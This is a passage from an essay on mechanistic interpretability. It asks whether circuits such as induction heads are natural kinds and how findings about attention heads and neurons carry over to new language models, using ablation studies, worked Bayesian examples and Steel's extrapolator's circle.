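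Taylor uses this to answer Craver, arguing that an account of kinds can explain what kinds are without being a tool for sorting things into kinds and non-kinds. Boyd's account may be a good explanation even though it is, in Taylor's phrase, "a bad cookie cutter". That may rescue the philosophical theory, but someone compiling a catalogue of circuits still needs a way to decide which ones are kinds.

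Taylor suggests looking instead at which groupings support successful predictions and explanations. Some researchers hold that all emotions involve appraising a situation as good or bad in some way. This idea predicts that many mammals should react emotionally to events, and it motivated experiments on lambs. But those experiments tested predictions about narrower groups. Sudden events should startle a lamb and raise its heart rate, while unfamiliar ones should make it turn and look. The broad category was useful mostly as a background assumption, so Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether emotions are a kind.

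The broad category of induction heads is in a similar position. It may be useful as a background idea, but researchers' successful predictions about the effects of removing heads came from separating the two types. By Taylor's method, there may be no fact about whether the broad category is a kind.

### Data that people have already filtered

Human choices also affect networks before anyone classifies their parts. Vision models learn mostly from photographs of things people find worth photographing, taken with cameras that suit human eyes. Language models learn from what people write. A sceptic can argue that when such networks converge, they converge on the world as people record it, not on a structure any capable learner would find.

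One reply is to train models on a much wider range of data, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. The sceptic can answer that people also designed the satellites and scanners, using their own theories and choosing the resolutions, so the wider range of data still consists of human measurements.

This argument is a good reason not to treat convergence as proof that networks have discovered the world's own categories, but a weaker reason to think that kinds of circuit are set by convention. Breeders made poodles and beagles what they are, but the two breeds differ however a taxonomist classifies them. Similarly, cameras and writers may help cause certain circuits without anyone deciding which circuits are alike.

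The argument does limit which networks we can generalize to. Finding Gabor-like filters in networks trained on photographs doesn't show that a network trained on radio signals will have them. Generalizations about induction heads should cover a wider range of networks, since induction heads have also formed in networks trained without any human text.

### Interests choose the question

Realists and pluralists can both reply to Craver that people choose the question, but facts about the world determine which groupings answer it. Onishi and Serpico accept this and conclude that if kinds depend on interests, at most pluralism follows, not the view that any grouping is as good as any other.

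The reply clearly succeeds against grouping heads by number. A head's number predicts nothing about a separately trained model, whatever researchers want or agree on. The number does help predict what a head does in fine-tuned copies of the same model, but that doesn't depend on how researchers choose to classify heads.

It also works when different purposes need different groupings. A developer who wants to stop a model from repeating a document word for word should concentrate on token-level heads, since Llama-2 paraphrased text after researchers removed those heads. A developer who wants to keep the document's contents secret has to do more, because a paraphrase also reveals them. Experiments determine which heads each developer has to remove, even though their aims differ.

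Similarly, the choice between coarse and fine descriptions of an algorithm isn't a matter of taste once we specify what the researcher knows and wants to predict.

However, a question may have more than one good answer. Suppose that grouping heads by their partner predicts how they respond to a change in position and which earlier heads they need, while grouping them by what they copy predicts when they form and which tasks fail without them. Each grouping supports two predictions, so counting them doesn't favor either. A researcher could break the tie by deciding which predictions matter more, but nothing about the heads requires that decision. The XOR networks are a harder case because the question was already precise and thousands of answers still satisfied it.

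The reply would also make too many groupings count as natural kinds. The grouping "heads whose removal lowers the score on this test by at least two points" is perfectly suited to one question but may be useless for predicting anything else. Onishi and Serpico similarly warn against treating every grouping as equally natural just because it depends on some real causal feature.

Onishi and Serpico quote a remark by Slater that suggests a better standard. Slater says it makes sense to treat a kind as fixed and objective when its status hardly changes across different ways of classifying. Token-level induction heads do fairly well by this standard, since the same grouping helps predict what a head copies, when it formed and what the model loses without it. The line between an induction head and its partner does poorly, because it changes when researchers ask about a different activity.

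## Using known circuits as prior expectations about a new model

Suppose that token-level induction heads are a natural kind, and that a company releases a language model nobody outside the company has examined. To expect induction heads in it, researchers must also assume that whatever produced them in earlier models operated in this one too. They can often check this assumption without examining the model's internals, because the main known conditions for induction heads concern a model's design and training data.

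For most other circuits, nobody knows the conditions, so researchers have only a record of where the circuits have turned up before. They can use that record to set a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing new evidence.

### What a catalogue entry should contain

A catalogue of circuits would be most useful if each entry also covered what to do when nothing turns up. An entry for token-level induction heads might look like this:

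| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| When to expect them | At least two layers, ordinary attention, and training text with enough repetition |
| What to look for | A head that attends to the token after an earlier match and copies it |
| Where to look | Any layer after the first |
| Which test to use | Repeated random tokens, then removing several high-scoring heads together |
| What an absence would mean | Probably a faulty test, otherwise unusual data or an unusual design |

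The entry gives no head numbers because these don't carry over between separately trained models. For example, *LEMON* (2026) describes a signal in the heads' attention that helps to detect when a model is making things up. At layer 30, head 13, this signal is close to its maximum in Llama-2-7B but vanishes in Mistral-7B, although both models have heads where it is strong.

If ablating an attention head changes nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because the head may still have been doing the job before it was removed. Later components may make up for part of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in the study of birdsong. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the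 song recovers.

### How much of a model the known types cover

A catalogue of known circuits can describe induction heads accurately and still leave out most of a model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured coverage for single neurons. They hoped that researchers might one day consult a "periodic table of neural circuits" when interpreting a new model.

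"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, recording every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, it found the best-correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. It then repeated the search among random mixtures of neurons, subtracted that average from the first, and called the neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

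In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed the test, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in a Pythia model, and 4.2% in the smallest GPT-2. Each comparison used models with the same design and training data, the conditions most favorable to finding universal neurons. But the test only counts matches between single neurons, so it can miss a feature that every model has if a network spreads that feature over several neurons, as InceptionV1 seems to do with some curves.

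The universal neurons were also unusual in tending to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time, with occasional strong responses. Most had a clear interpretation, such as responding to medical text or to a comma just before the current token. A researcher with only one model can use these properties to guess which of its neurons will appear in others. A follow-up with five more GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that universal neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them are still universal at the next stage. It also finds that ablating them significantly increases loss, so the few neurons that a catalogue could list do affect the model's performance.

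For attention heads, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried to cover everything. They had a language model write a short Python program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models: GPT-2, TinyLlama, a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Each program predicts from the text alone where the head will attend. Its score is

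Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

where A is the head's actual attention from one token to another, Â is the program's prediction, and the sums run over all pairs of tokens. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to the current one, and the program predicts 1 and 0. The score for that row is 0.9/1.1, or about 82%.

They then matched each head with the best program in the whole library. The main text reports average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, but an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. BERT scored lowest. A substantial fraction of heads scored below 60%.

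Many of the good matches were also easy to get, because those heads mostly attend to the first token of the text, which often means they are doing nothing. In TinyLlama, replacing the best-matched quarter of the heads with programs damaged the model at least as much as deleting them. A catalogue can therefore cover many heads without explaining much of what the model does.

### Heads in Llama and Qwen models

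In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched three Llama models and three Qwen models for important heads and found small groups that each matter mainly for one ability. Removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on school-level maths problems by about 41 percentage points, but its average score on general tests by only about 1.

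They also found "universal heads" in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models. "Universal" here means that a head matters for many tasks within one model, not that all models share it. Removing one such head from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 81 points in maths and 38 on the general tests.

Llama-3.1-8B has three of these heads: head 31 in the first layer and heads 29 and 31 in the second. The smallest Llama model, which also has 32 heads per layer, has them in the same three positions, plus one more in the first layer. If the head numbering in the two models were unrelated, the chance of this match would be about 1 in 8,000. The models most likely share some ancestry. If so, finding these heads in both models is closer to one independent observation than to two.

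The five heads for each of the four abilities that Bair and colleagues studied, plus the three universal heads, make up at most 23 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 2%. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) counts heads differently and reports a much higher share. It sorts heads into three roles on a simple logic task and finds all three in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. In Llama, 323 heads (32%) had one of these roles with one ordering of the prompt, and 377 (37%) did with another.

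Other work suggests that general patterns recur across developers more reliably than details do. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a text, in models from Qwen, Meta and Microsoft. Each model used between 42% and 58% of its retrieval heads in all five languages tested. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies models' tendency to favour words already in the prompt. It finds a core of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that serves many types of relation between words, and a similar core in two other models. A researcher could reasonably expect such a core in the next model, but would still have to find out which heads belong to it.

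### Word-sense heads in nine seeds

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested in more detail whether a finding about one model holds in others. They studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million weights, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from "lamb" to the word that settled its meaning. Ablating them made the model worse at distinguishing meanings.

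With the wording changed to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of", so it was apparently doing little more than attending to the previous token. Neither head worked well when a verb determined the meaning instead. In a model with 410 million weights, several heads passed these tests, but removing them had a much smaller effect.

Rivière and Trott repeated the search in nine versions of the smallest model, each trained with a different random seed. Attention to the deciding word rose most sharply between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every version, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the versions and in layer 4 in the rest.

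The tests with altered sentences and the ablations weren't repeated across seeds, so we don't know whether the heads in the other versions of the model distinguish meanings. In the original sentences, the deciding word always comes just before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would get a high score. Trott's separate study of previous-token heads used the same nine seeds and found the same split between layers 3 and 4. The two studies may have located some of the same heads, in which case they don't independently confirm each other.

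### Thirty models out of thirty

An invented example shows how much this sort of dependence can matter. Suppose researchers have looked for a circuit in 30 models and found it in all of them. Let f be the unknown fraction of models that have it, and suppose that at first they consider every value of f from 0 to 1 equally likely. A given f makes 30 successes in a row happen with probability f³⁰, so after seeing them the researchers should weight each value by f³⁰. The probability that the next model has the circuit is the weighted average of f:

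∫ f³¹ df / ∫ f³⁰ df = (1/32) / (1/31) = 31/32, or about 0.97

With s successes in n models, the same calculation gives (s + 1)/(n + 2).

This assumes that the models are independent. Suppose instead that they form three families of ten, perhaps because the members share training data or an ancestor, and that results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated models, each family counts as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent models. Together the 30 models count as 30/5.5, or about 5.5. Using this number for both s and n gives (5.5 + 1)/(5.5 + 2), or about 0.87. This is an approximation, but good enough for the purpose.

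The researchers now test a new model and get a negative result. Their test detects the circuit in 90% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm in 10% of those that don't.

If the first 30 models were independent, we expect about 969 of 1,000 new models in this position to have the circuit, and the test misses it in 97 of them. Of the 31 that lack it, 28 test negative. So 97 of the 125 negative results come from models that have the circuit, and a negative result lowers the probability that a model has it only to 0.78. If the first 30 came from three families, we expect about 866 to have the circuit, and the test misses it in 87 of them. Of the 134 that lack it, 121 test negative. A negative result then lowers the probability to 87/208, or 0.42.

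| | 30 independent models | Three families of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample | 30 | 5.5 |
| Before the test | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| After a negative result | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| After a positive result | 0.996 | 0.98 |

Both groups of researchers would have been confident before the test that the model had the circuit, and a positive result would have left them almost equally confident. After a negative result, the first group should suspect the test, while the second should think that the model probably lacks the circuit. Overcounting dependent models therefore does the most harm when the new model lacks the circuit, because researchers are then more likely to dismiss a correct negative result.

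Studying more models from the same families hardly helps. With 100 models in each of the three families instead of ten, the probability before the test would still be 0.87. Adding one model from each of seven new families to the original 30 would raise it to 0.93.

All 30 models have the circuit, so the results contain no variation from which to calculate the correlation, and the researchers have to estimate it from what they know about how developers made the models. The 30 models are also not the random sample that Godfrey-Smith's first form of inference requires because, as Trott points out, the models available for study exist to serve particular research or commercial interests. If the new model has an unusual design, even 30 independent successes may be weak evidence about it.

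### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers therefore need to know whether the new model is similar enough to the old ones. This leads to a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about inference in biology and the social sciences.

A researcher can infer a new model's circuits from an old model's if the two are alike inside, but seems to need to look inside the new one to find that out. Toxicologists face a similar problem when they test a chemical on rats because they can't ethically test it on people. The results are a good guide only if the chemical works in much the same way in humans, but if the toxicologists already knew how it works in humans, they wouldn't need to test it on rats.

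Steel argues that scientists don't have to compare every stage of a process in two systems. They first work out the stages in the system they can study, then compare it with the other system only at the stages where important differences are likely. If those match, they can infer the rest. When every earlier step has to act through one later step, they can compare just the later step, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

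Steel was not writing about neural networks, but his method suits them quite well. Suppose a company releases a language model in which every fourth layer uses ordinary attention and the others, like Mamba, keep a running summary of the text. Researchers want to know whether it completes repeated phrases with the induction circuit they know from transformers. They could go through the circuit stage by stage:

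- **A reason to copy.** The model learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, so there is little reason to expect a difference.
- **Recording the previous token.** A difference is likely here. In a transformer an earlier head does this, but in Mamba a short convolution does.
- **Finding the match.** This could also differ, because the model could use either an attention head or the running summary.
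- **Copying the answer.** If an attention head finds the match, it probably copies the token in the usual way.

The researchers could test the doubtful stages with two experiments. In one, they would block the convolutions' access to the previous token. In the other, they would ablate the attention heads that score highest on repeated random tokens. If both interventions stop the model from copying, it probably uses an induction head that gets previous-token information from the convolutions. The researchers would then have learned, without tracing the whole network, that the catalogue's prediction was right about the algorithm but not about the previous-token head.

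Steel's method reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because it relies on a judgement about where differences are likely. Biologists can base that judgement on long experience of comparing species, but a new architecture may have no close relatives. Before anyone found evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, few people would have listed an induction head's partner as a stage where models were likely to differ.

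The circle is also less of an obstacle when a model's weights are public, because a researcher who is willing to do the work can examine every part of the model. When a company keeps the weights secret, outsiders can't compare the internal stages and have to rely on what they know about the causes.

### Stating what is supposed to carry over

Before asking whether a result carries over, one has to say exactly what the result is. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often leave this vague. They use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of causal question:

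- **Association.** Does a head's attention pattern go with copying?
- **Intervention.** Does removing the head reduce copying, on average, over the prompts tested?
- **Counterfactual.** Would the model have failed on this particular prompt without the head?

Evidence that answers one of these questions doesn't settle the ones below it. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. For example, a paper may call something "the circuit" for a task when the experiments show only that changing it affects the task. A catalogue that repeated such claims would lead readers to predict more than the evidence supports. Someone who reads that a circuit is necessary for copying will expect copying to fail when they remove that circuit from the next model, although another circuit may be able to take over.

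They also recommend the theory of transportability, which gives conditions under which a causal effect measured in one setting holds in another. Suppose, for example, that removing a group of heads lowers accuracy by 60 points on nonsense text and 5 points on ordinary text. On a test that is half nonsense, the average drop is 32.5 points. In a setting where only 10% of the text is nonsense, we should expect a drop of 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5 points. We can predict the new average because the effect on each type of text has stayed the same.

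This works well for moving between sets of prompts in a single model. Moving to another model requires assuming that the heads there have the same effect on each type of text, which is the premise in question. Joshi and colleagues mostly leave the use of transportability in interpretability to future research, so they explain what one would need to know but don't yet provide it.

Hu and colleagues ask which description of a mechanism stays the same when conditions change. They propose treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds that a single head does a job in one model shouldn't assume that a single head does it in the next, because the stable description may be at the level of the algorithm or of a group of neurons. They cite work in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features, but the larger subspaces those features occupied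 were reproducible. In that case, it would be more useful to catalogue the subspaces than the features.

Their paper is an argument with examples and doesn't report a new experiment, but the advice is practical. Each catalogue entry could state the most detailed description that has held up across models and the more detailed ones that have failed.

### Seeing what the catalogue lists

People who have a list of known circuits will tend to find them. For example, choosing the best match from the program library that Hayes and colleagues built always produces an answer, even for a head that no program fits. Someone who recorded the labels without the scores would have a complete but misleading map of BERT. Good scores can mislead too. Hayes and colleagues warn that heads in the same category can differ substantially, since a head that usually attends to the first token may occasionally do something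 else, and that behavior could be what matters.

The tests in a catalogue also limit what its users can discover. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Nobody would discover the difference without a magnet. Joshi and colleagues also warn that people may project human concepts onto structure that doesn't fit those concepts. The catalogue would make this worse if researchers mostly record the mechanisms they find easy to recognise, as a sceptic about curve detectors might say they do.

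Studying a new model without consulting known circuits reduces the bias toward finding them again, but it takes a long time. The OpenAI team spent months on ten curve detectors, and no one can repeat that for every neuron in every new model. Some bias also remains, because researchers remember what they found in earlier models even without a written catalogue.

It seems best to use the catalogue of known circuits to make specific predictions that can fail. Before examining the model, researchers could write down which circuits they expect, which tests should detect them and what score would count as a failure. They could set that score by running the same tests on a network with random weights, and they should be able to record "no match". Some of the team could also study a sample of the model's components without seeing the catalogue. If they keep finding important mechanisms that aren't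 listed, the catalogue is too narrow for this model.

### Whether automation makes priors unnecessary

Automated tools could make it largely pointless to predict a new model's circuits from known ones. If a program can find the circuits in any new model in an afternoon, there seems to be no reason to guess them first.

Bair and colleagues' method shows how cheap such a search can be. The obvious way to find the five heads that matter most for maths in Llama-3.1-8B is to remove each of its 1,024 heads in turn, keep the one with the largest effect, and repeat this four more times. That takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Their method instead removes many randomly chosen heads at once, in a different combination each time, and looks for a few heads that explain the results. If yᵢ is the model's accuracy in evaluation i, it chooses an effect xⱼ for each head to minimise

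(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

Here M is the number of evaluations, β₀ is the accuracy with nothing removed, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if evaluation i removed head j and 0 otherwise. λ sets the strength of the last term, which pushes most of the effects to zero, much as Olshausen and Field's penalty did for patterns in photographs. With 100 evaluations, the method found five heads whose removal lowered the maths score by 48 points, compared with 55 points for the five found by the slow search.

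Trott considers the objection that automated tools remove the need to generalise. He replies that a theory of which findings generalise would explain what makes two models alike or different, so having one is itself a sign of progress. He adds that if the tools described thousands of models, researchers would need concepts for organising the results, such as his five axes of correspondence. He hopes for something like a family tree of models that predicts which of them share which mechanisms.

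These are good reasons to want a theory, but they don't show that someone with one model and a fast tool needs a prior. The errors that automated searches make are a better reason to have one. Bair and colleagues compared their results with a ranking based on removing heads one at a time. On average, 100 evaluations recovered half of the top two heads and a third of the top five, while 300 recovered two-thirds of the top two and just over half of the top five. They explain that only two heads matter much for maths in this model, so the rest of the ranking is mostly noise. Even so, a researcher who runs the quick search once and doesn't find a particular head hasn't learned much.

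As with lookalike curve detectors, searching many components can produce many false alarms. Suppose 5 of 1,024 heads perform some function, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. It will flag about 4.5 of the right heads and 102 of the wrong ones, so only about 4% of the flagged heads are genuine. If a researcher uses a prior from earlier models to narrow the search to 50 heads that include the right five, the same test will flag only about 4.5 wrong heads, so about half of the flagged heads will be genuine.

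Researchers also have to choose which abilities to test for. Bair and colleagues found heads for maths, code, swearing and rhyming because they supplied tests for them. Their method won't reveal the mechanism behind an ability nobody has thought to test, and a catalogue of mechanisms found in other models is one source of ideas for new tests.

Automation may improve priors more than it replaces them. If a search takes 100 evaluations, researchers can run it on models from many separate families, including designs they expect to lack the circuit. They could then estimate how often the circuit occurs, how strongly results within a family are correlated, and how often the test fails. The example of the 30 models had to use made-up values for these numbers.
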